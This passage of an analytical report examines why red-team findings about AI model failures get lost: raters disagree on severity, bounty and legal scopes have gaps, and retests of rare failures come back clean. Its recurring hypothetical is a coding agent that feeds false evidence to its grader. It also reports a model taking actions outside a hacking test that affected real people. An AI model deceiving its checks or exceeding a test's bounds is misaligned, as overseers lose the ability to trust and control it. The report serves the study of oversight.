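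If raters used track records to decide whose reports to read first, people who look for unusual failures would be at a disadvantage. Suppose two red-teamers have each filed 20 accurate reports. One specialises in familiar problems and has had 16 fixed, for a score of 0.76. The other looks for rare and strange behaviour and has had four fixed, for a score of 0.19. Raters would leave the second red-teamer's next report until last, even though both have been equally accurate, and another unfixed report would lower the score further.

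### What fixers need and what reporters send

Report quality may explain some of these differences. Bettenburg, Just and colleagues studied it directly in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), surveying experienced developers and reporters from Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They kept 130 consistent replies from developers and 215 from reporters. The share of developers who ranked an item among the three most helpful, counting only those who had used it when fixing bugs, was 83% for steps to reproduce the bug, 57% for stack traces (a list of what the program was doing when it failed), 51% for test cases and zero for the severity label. Severity may still affect whether a developer opens the report at all.

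The researchers then compared rankings, using a measure that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. There was almost no correlation (−0.035) between the items developers found most helpful and the items reporters most often supplied. But reporters' guesses about which items developers would find most helpful had a correlation of 0.839 with the developers' own ranking. Reporters knew what to send but didn't send it, probably because it was hard to get. Three-quarters of the reporters who had supplied a test case put it among the three hardest items to provide, and half said the same of steps to reproduce.

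These reporters had each filed at least 25 reports, so inexperience is a poor explanation, and training them to write better reports would not help much. Bettenburg and colleagues recommend tools that capture the information automatically. An AI company is well placed to do this because its systems can attach the full log, the model version and the settings to a report without the red-teamer typing anything.

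Automatic capture would not supply everything. Only 22% of the developers who had used a description of the expected behaviour ranked it among the most helpful items, presumably because it is usually obvious that a program should not crash. But with an alignment failure, people may disagree about what the model should have done, and no log contains the answer. The reporter may also be needed later, and a process that ends the finder's involvement at filing loses that help. Breu, Premraj and colleagues (2010) analysed the questions asked in 600 Mozilla and Eclipse reports and concluded that users continue to have an active role after they file.

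### "Works for me"

Developers who cannot make a bug happen may close the report as not reproducible, or "works for me". *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) counted these closures in five open-source projects and one company's private tracker. Developers had closed 17% of reports as not reproducible at least once (32,124 of 188,319, excluding duplicates and invalid reports).

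Developers did look into these reports, which drew about as many comments and participants as others and stayed active nearly three months longer on average. On one Eclipse report, 28 people wrote 62 comments trying to work out how to trigger the bug.

Only 3% of the reports closed as "not reproducible" were later marked fixed. The researchers read 120 of these and found that about two-thirds had led to a code change, so roughly 2% of all "not reproducible" reports described real bugs that someone later fixed. In one Eclipse case, the reporter sent a more precise description, and the developer found that the fault appeared after several clicks on the "Apply" button.

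The 2% includes only reports that somebody took up again, so the share that described real bugs may be higher. But the other 98% were not necessarily lost. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues classified 1,643 reports by the reason developers could not reproduce them, and the largest group described bugs that other fixes had already removed. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) similarly analyzes 576 newer reports from Firefox and Eclipse. The table matches the two studies' categories as closely as possible.

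| Why developers could not reproduce the bug | Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues, six projects | Rahman and colleagues, Firefox | Rahman and colleagues, Eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fixed, or a duplicate | 45% | 27% | 31% |
| Different set-up or outside software | 24% | 2% | 2% |
| Missing information | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| Disagreement about what the program should do | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| The failure comes and goes | 3% | 26% | 3% |
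| Other | 2% | 38% | 41% |

In the older study, real failures could most easily have been missed among the reports put down to different set-ups, missing information or intermittent failures, which together make up 41% of those classified. That figure is only a rough guide, because the one private company supplied 643 of the 1,643 classified reports but only 2% of all the "not reproducible" reports.

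Intermittent failures are the closest match to a model that misbehaves in one run out of five, and their share ranges from 3% in Eclipse to 26% in Firefox. The figures in this table can't be applied to an AI company, but the way developers treat such failures is more informative. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 13 developers, four from Mozilla, who said they ask the reporter for crash data, search the logs and look for colleagues who have seen something similar. But they also give intermittent bugs low priority and close them if nobody encounters them again for a certain time, such as 12 weeks. When a report lacks information, the reporter may have only two weeks to supply it.

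Closing old reports saves time, and some projects do it automatically. Firefox's tracker had a standard message for reports that had gone a long time without comment, which gave two weeks' notice of closure. According to the message, a report that no second user had confirmed within three months was very unlikely to lead to a fix. That may well be true, but it is partly self-fulfilling, since developers are unlikely to fix a bug they have stopped looking at. Confirmation by a second user is also a poor test for a failure that one red-teamer found in an unreleased model, because few other people have had a chance to see it. A wait long enough for a common failure to recur may also be far too short for a rare one.

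Wrongly closing a bug report can have serious consequences. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues describe a person who told Facebook about a real flaw that let anyone post on other users' pages. Engineers did not act on the report, replying that it lacked the technical detail they needed to reproduce the problem. They had applied a normal rule about incomplete reports without considering how much damage this one described.

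Effort seems to affect what happens to a report. The private company in the study, which made mobile apps, closed only 4% of its reports as not reproducible and later marked 17% of those as fixed. For Firefox, the figures were 28% and 1%. The researchers suggest that a business has more at stake and more paid time to spend on difficult bugs, but they add that the company may just have had a policy of closing reports quickly. We can't tell from one company which explanation is right, but the gap is large enough to suggest that "not reproducible" often reflects how hard someone tried to reproduce the bug as well as the bug itself.

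### Failures with no faulty line

Even when a Vista report was reassigned many times, someone could usually fix the bug by changing a piece of the 40 million lines of code. Each reassignment could bring the report closer to the person who wrote that piece. A model may have no such piece, and each team can investigate honestly and find nothing wrong with its own part. Guo and Zimmermann's respondents said that hot potatoes were frequent for components that several teams shared, for bugs with unclear ownership or incomplete steps to reproduce, and near milestones. A strange behaviour that appears in a new model just before release could meet all of these conditions. Bug pong was uncommon at Microsoft, but that is only weak evidence that it is uncommon at AI companies.

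Developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said that a bug can be hard to reproduce when a program draws random numbers from an unknown starting point, a cause the researchers had missed. This is a special case in most software, but language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an AI company's fixers face it routinely.

The most common reason for marking a report "not reproducible" is that another repair has already removed the bug. This reason is also harder to trust with models. One Firefox developer closed a report this way "since we don't know which checkin [code change] fixed this". That was probably harmless, because the fault was gone and a later change was unlikely to bring the same fault back. Retraining a model, however, can change its behaviour everywhere at once. The prompt in an old report may stop producing the failure while a slightly different prompt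 still does. A fixer who tries only the original prompt on the new version, and closes the report when the failure doesn't appear, is following ordinary software practice but may be discarding a real finding.

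## Whether raters agree on severity, and what their scales leave out

Severity labels did little to help the developers Bettenburg and colleagues surveyed, but a label can affect how soon anyone opens a report. If two competent raters would label the same event differently, what happens to a finding depends partly on who rates it. Researchers in medicine and computer security have tested whether raters agree by asking several people to rate the same event.

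### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of events on which two raters give the same answer. This can be badly misleading when most events are minor. Suppose two raters each sort the same 100 reports into "severe" and "minor", with these invented results:

| | Second rater: severe | Second rater: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: severe | 1 | 4 | 5 |
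| First rater: minor | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The raters agree on 92 reports, which sounds excellent. But two people who each picked five reports at random and called them severe would agree almost as often. The chance that both would call a given report severe is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and the chance that both would call it minor is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, which makes 0.905 in total. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

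kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If both raters had called half the reports severe and still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84. The low kappa in the example reflects a real problem, because the raters agreed on only one of the nine reports that at least one of them called severe.

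In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners reviewed prisoners' medical records. They agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether there had been avoidable harm, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.12. An AI company that reported 93% agreement among its raters without giving kappa would therefore have told us very little.

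The researchers also compared the GPs' judgements with their own in 335 cases. Raw agreement was lower, at 69%, but kappa was higher, at 0.37. The GPs often thought a prisoner had come to harm where the researchers saw poor care but no harm. We don't know who was right, but we would expect this pattern if second readers tend to rate findings as less severe.

### Hospital harm scales

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a harm scale for incident reports. Version 1.2 runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) tested versions 1.1 and 1.2 by asking managers responsible for quality, risk and safety to rate written descriptions of patient events. The version 1.1 survey went to 921 managers in 2011, and the version 1.2 survey went to 13,280 in 2012.

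In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of the managers chose the same level, whichever version they used. Kappa was 0.51 for the older version and 0.47 for the newer one, and it rose to 0.58 when the researchers counted only more experienced raters. They describe all three values as moderate.

Rewriting the scale mostly shifted the disagreement to different levels. Managers had trouble telling "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm" in version 1.1, and moderate harm from the levels on either side of it in version 1.2. A disagreement between neighbouring levels may not matter much unless the hospital investigates everything above a threshold that falls between them.

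Some disagreements are much wider. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, 110 nurses rated a mislabelled specimen as moderate harm and 103 rated it as a "sentinel event", a term hospitals use for the gravest incidents. A mislabelled specimen may hurt nobody if a colleague notices the error, or it may lead to a patient getting somebody else's diagnosis. Perhaps one group rated the harm described and the other rated the harm that could have followed. AHRQ's patient-safety site, PSNet (2015), summarises another study in which nurses using AHRQ's definitions also agreed relatively poorly.

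Many hospitals classify drug errors with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* describes the index's nine categories. Category A is for circumstances that could cause an error, B to D for errors that did no harm, E to H for harmful errors, and I for errors that led to death.

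In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three experts independently applied the index to 118 errors in prescriptions for feeding sick children through a vein. At least two experts chose the same category for 85 of the errors (72%), but all three agreed on only 23. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. All 23 unanimous ratings were in category C, one of the no-harm categories, so the three experts never all agreed on a category that involved harm.

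Staff who rate their own reports may also avoid the top of the scale. Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017), in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, write that reporters often hesitate to assign high severity ratings and that many leave the rating blank. The rating errors at Ninewells were in the opposite direction. The direction probably depends on what a high rating leads to, such as a welcome investigation or an awkward conversation with a manager.

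Wang and colleagues trained software to rate incidents. Their best system found 83% to 84% of the incidents that local managers had confirmed as extreme risk, but only 7% to 11% of the incidents it flagged as extreme had that rating. Because extreme-risk incidents made up less than 1% of the reports, many false alarms were to be expected. A system trained on human ratings also learns any habit the raters have of rating a certain kind of incident too low.

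### Security professionals and CVSS

Software companies use a more elaborate scale for security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker could exploit it over a network and how much it would expose confidential data. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means no severity, 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 to 10 is critical.

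Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each from a set of eight. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the variation in people's answers with the variation expected from random answers. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. When 60% of people choose one of two options, the answers vary nearly as much as coin tosses, so the coefficient is about 0.04.

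| What raters had to decide | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over a network or from the user's own machine? | Google Chrome flaw | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| The same | Adobe Acrobat flaw | Own machine, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Must a user do something for the attack to work? | Malicious link to a website | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
| The same | Malicious code stored on a website | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
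| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component's security boundary? | Five flaws | No, about 60% | 0.04–0.08 |

Participants agreed least on the question about damage spreading, which CVSS calls "scope". One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The answer to the question about stored code depends on whether visiting a web page counts as doing something. Under the official guidance it does, but about 30% of the participants had never read any CVSS documentation. Participants who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but years of experience with CVSS made no difference.

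These figures overstate how inconsistent CVSS scores are in general, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts had said cause disagreement. But the flaws were ordinary. They included examples of the top three types on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, and most participants said they often rated similar flaws. Raters of a novel model failure would have no familiar type to compare it with and no official guidance to look up.

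Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again without being told anything new about them, and 40 (68%) gave at least one a different severity. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 67 stayed at the same level, 24 went down and 27 went up, so there was no downward drift.

Rating errors can cause serious findings to be lost even when the errors have no overall bias. Any error in rating a finding that belongs at the top of the scale will lower its rating. Findings rated too high also get attention, so somebody is likely to discover the mistake, while those rated too low wait in a queue where nobody looks at them again. A company with unbiased raters could therefore lose severe findings more often than it overrates less severe ones.

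Duplicate records provide a natural version of the same test. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) found eight duplicate entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a US public catalogue of security flaws, and five had different CVSS scores. Two entries from the same bug report were rated medium and critical. Eight duplicates are too few to estimate a rate of disagreement. More worrying, developers at Mozilla had given 2,317 of 2,455 bug reports (94%) a priority before the security team assessed them, so a specialist's rating may come too late to change the order in which people work.

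It is harder to find out how often raters change a severity label after first assigning it. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) used 361,006 Eclipse reports from a public dataset that keeps only one severity value for each report, so nobody can tell from the dataset whether a bug labeled minor always had that label or was downgraded.

### A deception with no victim

Disagreement between raters is a problem even when their scale is suitable, but a scale may also have no suitable place for an alignment failure. Suppose an AI company uses an agent for its own programming work and a second model, the grader, to score the results. Over several weeks, the agent repeatedly gives the grader false evidence that its code works, though no outsider told it to. Nobody has been hurt, no customer has seen the output, and nothing has broken.

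This could be a quirk of one badly designed task, or a general tendency to deceive whatever checks the agent's work, which would be alarming if the company relied on similar checks elsewhere. A sensible rater would want somebody to find out which it is. Companies publish few of the rules their staff use for such cases, so the best available guides are their rules for outside reporters and the laws on what they must report to governments.

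### Scoring the harm that happened

The deception would rank near the bottom of the hospital scales. In the medication index, categories E and above require actual harm to a patient, and *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* lists them as running from temporary harm (E) to permanent harm (G) and death (I). If the agent's false evidence were a prescribing error, it would stay in the no-harm categories however often it happened. Ranking by harm works for a hospital that wants to count injuries, but it is a poor way to decide what to investigate, and England's health service has moved away from severity thresholds for that purpose.

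Some hospitals try to account for future harm. The US Veterans Administration developed a scale, which Wang and colleagues' software imitated, that combines an incident's severity with its likelihood of recurring. That would help with a fault known to recur, but the rater has to guess the likelihood for a novel failure, and guessing that it is probably a one-off lowers the rating.

The European Union's rules for AI also concentrate on harm that has already happened. The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report serious harm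 to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The law firm BCLP also lists a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The deceptive agent has caused none of these. In ALLAI's words, a model need only be "reasonably suspected to have caused" a disruption, but the disruption must have happened. If the agent had broken into the grader's files, the company might have to consider whether this was a cybersecurity breach. It would have some freedom to decide, since the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins.

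The company might instead discuss the deception in the safety report that the Code requires before a model goes on the market. That report covers possible harm and must estimate the risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code accepts a simple label such as "moderate" or "critical", or a table that combines probability and impact, but that developers lack specific guidance on how to express uncertainty. They add that loss of control is especially hard to measure because there is no relevant historical data. A rater choosing between "moderate" and "critical" for the deceptive agent therefore has no past cases to go by.

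### Requiring an attacker

Security scales don't have this weakness. A flaw can be rated critical in CVSS before anybody has exploited it, because the rater considers what a competent attacker could do. Unfortunately, this means the questions are about an attacker. One concerns the privileges "an attacker must possess", and another concerns whether the attack needs help from another person.

A rater could give the deceptive agent a CVSS score above zero by treating the agent as the attacker and the grader's scores as the data it corrupted. Another rater could decide that the company had lost nothing of value, which should make the CVSS severity "none". Both readings are defensible, and a company that used CVSS for such cases could expect at least as much disagreement as Wunder and colleagues found.

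Microsoft has a separate scale for AI flaws, which it announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). In the version online in November 2024, Microsoft rated a flaw critical if it let an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user had to click on something, the rating dropped one level to "important". For a flaw that only "allows an attacker to influence or manipulate the generated output", the severity column listed "content-related issue" instead of a level. Microsoft assessed those issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI.

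That table has no rating for a model that learns in ordinary training to deceive its grader. If an outsider had tampered with the training data to cause the same deception, and the model's output went directly to other users, Microsoft would rate the tampering as critical. Those users would be just as exposed in either case.

Google excludes such cases more explicitly. When it launched a dedicated reward programme for flaws found in its AI products, it left out alignment issues and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encouraged researchers to report both, but did not think a reward programme was the right way to handle them.

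Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "rogue actions" among the problems that qualify. But TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the most serious category as "attacks that modify the state of the victim's account or data", and the deceptive agent has not attacked an account or made anyone a victim in this sense.

A newer proposal also starts from what a person does to a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed an industry scale for jailbreak severity, modelled on CVSS, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Such a scale could make jailbreak ratings more consistent, but it would not cover the deceptive agent, which nobody had jailbroken.

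These rules include an attacker because raters can't judge how bad a flaw could be without some idea of who might exploit it and what they could reach. Ziosi and colleagues point out that "threat modelling" in cybersecurity means working out the threats to a system, whereas people in AI safety sometimes use the term for threats from the system. A rater could adapt the security method by asking what the agent could do with its existing access if it deceived every check on its work. The rater could then assign a severity rating without needing an attacker or a victim, but would still not know how likely the worst case was.

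### Requiring a known category

A rule can also exclude a finding because nobody thought of it when they drew up the list, which happens in hospitals too. Wang and colleagues cite a US reporting system in which 25% of reports were labelled "miscellaneous" or "other", and an experiment in which 446 hospital staff watched videos and decided whether each showed a fall. Staff reached no consensus on five of the 14 scenarios, and they were less likely to count a fall if the person landed on something higher than the ground. Given this disagreement over falls, people are also unlikely to agree on when a model's misleading report becomes "deception".

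OpenAI leaves more room for unlisted failures than Google or Microsoft. In March 2026 it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. The program covers several listed kinds of problem, plus any case in which one of OpenAI's agents "performs some potentially harmful action not listed above". A report of such a case doesn't have to involve an attacker or actual damage, but it must show "plausible and material harm".

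The finder of the deceptive agent would therefore have to explain how false evidence in a grading system could plausibly lead to material harm. That may be possible if the grader decides which code goes into a product. If it only produces scores for a research team, the finder would need to show that the agent also deceives other checks, which is what an investigation was supposed to establish. The report can be submitted under the catch-all category, but the finder has to do much of the investigating.

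OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they open "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to SecurityWeek, the top reward of $7,500 is for severe issues that the finder can reproduce consistently and for which they recommend clear fixes. These terms favour familiar failures, because it is easier to recommend a fix for something that people have fixed before. OpenAI requires one familiar kind of attack, in which hidden text takes over a victim's agent, to work at least half the time, but it does not apply that threshold to these other flaws.

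Microsoft's AI table ended with a notice that new kinds of vulnerability might appear, and that Microsoft could classify them "at our discretion". This leaves room for novel failures but doesn't help anyone rate them. Two raters who use their discretion on the same strange event have even less to help them agree than the managers who used AHRQ's scale.

### Where the deception could count

California has come closest to writing a rule for the deceptive agent. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As enacted in September 2025, it defines four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring".

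Deception is its own category, and an incident doesn't need a victim or an attacker to fall under it. But a company would still have to answer three questions about the agent to know whether to file a report.

The company would first need to decide whether the grader is part of its "controls or monitoring". A grader that blocks bad code from entering a product looks like a control. It is less clear whether a grader that only produces training scores counts, although a developer that trains on those scores relies on them to shape its models' behaviour.

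The deception also counts only if it happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agent was doing ordinary work, so this exemption for evaluations would not apply. If the agent had behaved the same way in a red team's test for deception, the company would have had nothing to report. The exemption is sensible, because a company that had to report every test that elicited deception might run fewer tests. It appears not to cover a test with another purpose, such as a programming exam in which the agent unexpectedly cheats.

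Finally, the deception has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve certain conduct, such as the model evading its developer's control. Few raters could say confidently whether several weeks of false evidence had materially increased that risk, so two conscientious companies could look at the same logs and disagree about whether to file a report.

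The answer also affects the deadline. A company has 15 days to report from "discovering the critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company could argue that it had at first discovered only odd behaviour, and that the 15 days started when its raters decided the behaviour qualified. The state is to review some of the law's definitions every year, including that of a "frontier model", but the definition of a critical safety incident is not on the list.

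Small changes to the facts would produce quite different results under these rules.

| Rule | The deceptive agent | A change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2024 | No matching entry; Microsoft may classify it at its discretion | A malicious web page makes the agent leak another user's data without a click: critical |
| Google's bounty, at launch | Out of scope, though Google invites a report | An attacker uses the agent to alter a victim's account: most serious category |
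| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | In scope if the finder shows plausible and material harm | The agent carries out a disallowed action at scale on OpenAI's website: a listed category |
| SB 53, as enacted | Reportable if it subverts monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | It happens in a test designed to elicit deception: not reportable |
| EU Code, July 2025 | None of the harms with a listed deadline | The agent seriously disrupts a power grid: report within two days |

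An employee who found the deceptive agent would not normally report it to a bounty programme, so the bounty results are only a guide to how companies sort such problems. The results would matter more if an internal team used the same categories for its own tickets.

### The case for narrow scopes

People who run these programmes have good reason to exclude some reports, because each exclusion saves a rater from investigating something that would probably not lead to a fix. A team that accepts every complaint about a model's behaviour will spend much of its time reading about rude answers. OpenAI turns away jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. In its earlier criteria, Google (2023) excluded problems it already knew about and harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools.

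Evidence also suggests that it is a mistake to score everything on one scale. Wunder and colleagues included two weaknesses that can't do any damage by themselves, such as a web server that reveals which software version it runs. Participants disagreed about whether CVSS was suitable for these weaknesses at all. One deliberately gave a false answer about how an attack would arrive, because that was the only way to get the low score they thought was right. Another complained that clients insist on CVSS scores even where the system doesn't fit. In such cases, it may be better for a security team to leave a weakness unrated than to invent a score.

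A different team may also be better at handling behavioural failures. A security engineer can close a hole in the software around a model, but may be unable to change how the model was trained or check whether it behaves similarly on other tasks. If the report about the deceptive agent goes straight to people who can do both, marking it "out of scope" is good routing. The teams behind OpenAI's safety and security bounties may pass reports to each other according to scope and ownership.

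California's narrow definition can be defended in a similar way, since an emergency office could do little with thousands of strange transcripts. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The deceptive agent might appear in one of these summaries even if it never qualified as an incident.

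These arguments are convincing only if there is another team to take the finding, with its own way of rating severity and someone responsible for reading incoming reports. Under Microsoft's scheme, a report that left the security queue as a "content-related issue" had no severity level, so its urgency depended entirely on the next team. An AI company could check how well such handoffs work by taking a year of reports that one team declined as out of scope and counting how many another team later rated.

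## Why a rare model failure may not reappear when retested

A finding can reach the right team with a fair severity rating and still go unfixed if the fixer closes it as not reproducible. With a language model, a retest that doesn't reproduce the failure may be very weak evidence against the finding.

### How many reruns it takes

Let *p* be the chance that one run of a task produces the failure, so that the chance of a clean run is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

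chance of seeing the failure at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a failure happens in one run out of 1,000. A fixer who reruns the task 20 times has about a 2% chance of seeing the failure, because the chance of 20 clean runs is 0.999^20, or 98%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the fixer needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 runs, which rounds up to 2,995. If the company releases the model and people use it for this task ten million times, the failure will happen about 10,000 times.

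| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Cases in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 | 2,000,000 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 29,956 | 1,000 |

A short retest can miss even a fairly common failure. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, someone who repeated the test five times would have had a 31% chance of not seeing the failure.

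Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer failures in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, giving 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, with randomness turned off, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these may be scoring errors, because a judge's mistakes, even if rare, also add up over 10,000 answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests even if the model never answered harmfully.

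The failure rate in a red-teamer's report can also mislead fixers. In the invented case of the coding agent, the red-teamer started counting only because the agent made a false report, and then saw four honest ones. The red-teamer might naturally summarize this as one failure in five, but if the agent had already done 500 similar tasks honestly, the rate is probably far below 20%. A fixer who believes the 20% figure will take 20 clean reruns as near-proof that the red-teamer was wrong.

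### What a clean retest rules out

Twenty clean runs do establish something. The highest failure rate that would still give *n* clean runs at least 5% of the time is:

upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a failure doesn't appear in any of 20 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 14%. For large *n*, the bound after *n* runs without a failure is close to 3/*n*, which gives 15% for 20 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. After 20 such runs, the fixer can reasonably say that the failure happens in fewer than 14% of runs, but not that it has gone away. A model that failed 10% of the time would still pass 20 runs in a row about one time in eight.

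To judge the probability that the report is true, which is different from the bound, the rater also needs to estimate how likely it was to be true before the retest. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the report describes a real failure with a rate of 0.1%, and a 50% chance that it is a mistake. After 20 clean reruns, the chance that the failure is real has fallen only to 49.5%. If the report had described a failure with a rate of 20%, the same reruns would have cut the chance to about 1%.

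Fixers face the same problem when they check a repair. If a failure occurs in 0.1% of runs, 20 test runs will show no failures 98% of the time even if the fixer has changed nothing, so the first fix they try will probably seem to work. If 2,995 runs showed no failures, that would be good evidence that the rate had fallen below 0.1%, but it might have fallen only slightly. The fixer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

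Requiring a retest with no failures can also lead a team to reject a good repair. If a repair cut the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the model would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. Comparing failure counts before and after the repair is more informative, but it requires someone to have measured the original rate.

### When a rerun is not a repeat

All these calculations assume that the failure is as likely in the retest as it was originally, which is often untrue. The company may have updated the model or its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives it. The model may have had notes from earlier sessions in its memory, or the finder may have talked to it for an hour before the failure. In the coding-agent case, if the test suite doesn't crash during the retest, the agent has no crash to misreport, so even a thousand runs without a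 false report would not be evidence against the finding.

Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A fixer who tidies up the red-teamer's prompt before retesting may therefore make the failure much rarer.

A tester who shortens a long task to save time may also miss a rare failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after seeing novel failures that its pre-release tests had missed. The model was trained to keep working for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, a 500-step task would have at least one failure 39% of the time, compared with 1% for a ten-step version.

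A model's output can vary even when the input is identical. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

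The answers differed because the number of other requests on the server varied. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference in the totals can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

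The differences in how the model described Feynman's birthplace were harmless, but if the eight unusual answers had been the start of a harmful action, 20 reruns at the same settings would have had only a 15% chance of showing it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* warns that in models that reason at length, small rounding differences near the beginning can lead to quite different chains of thought. The number and version of the chips can also change the answer.

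Exact replay makes a model run slower. Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, and describes an option to reuse the same seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Replaying a failure with the same seed would let a fixer look for its cause, but finding out how common the failure is takes many runs with different seeds.

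A finder who wants someone else to be able to repeat a failure should record:

- the exact model version, and which safeguards were on;
- the system prompt, the model's memory and the whole conversation, word for word;
- the tools, what each one returned, and the state of any files the model could reach;
- the temperature, the seed and other sampling settings;
- the serving software, the chips and, if the system logs it, the batch size;
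- how many attempts there were, including clean ones and any in which the finder rewound the conversation and tried again;
- what made the finder, or an automated judge, count the result as a failure.

Most of this is information that software can capture, but only the finder may know about earlier attempts that nobody saved.

### Estimating what reruns would miss

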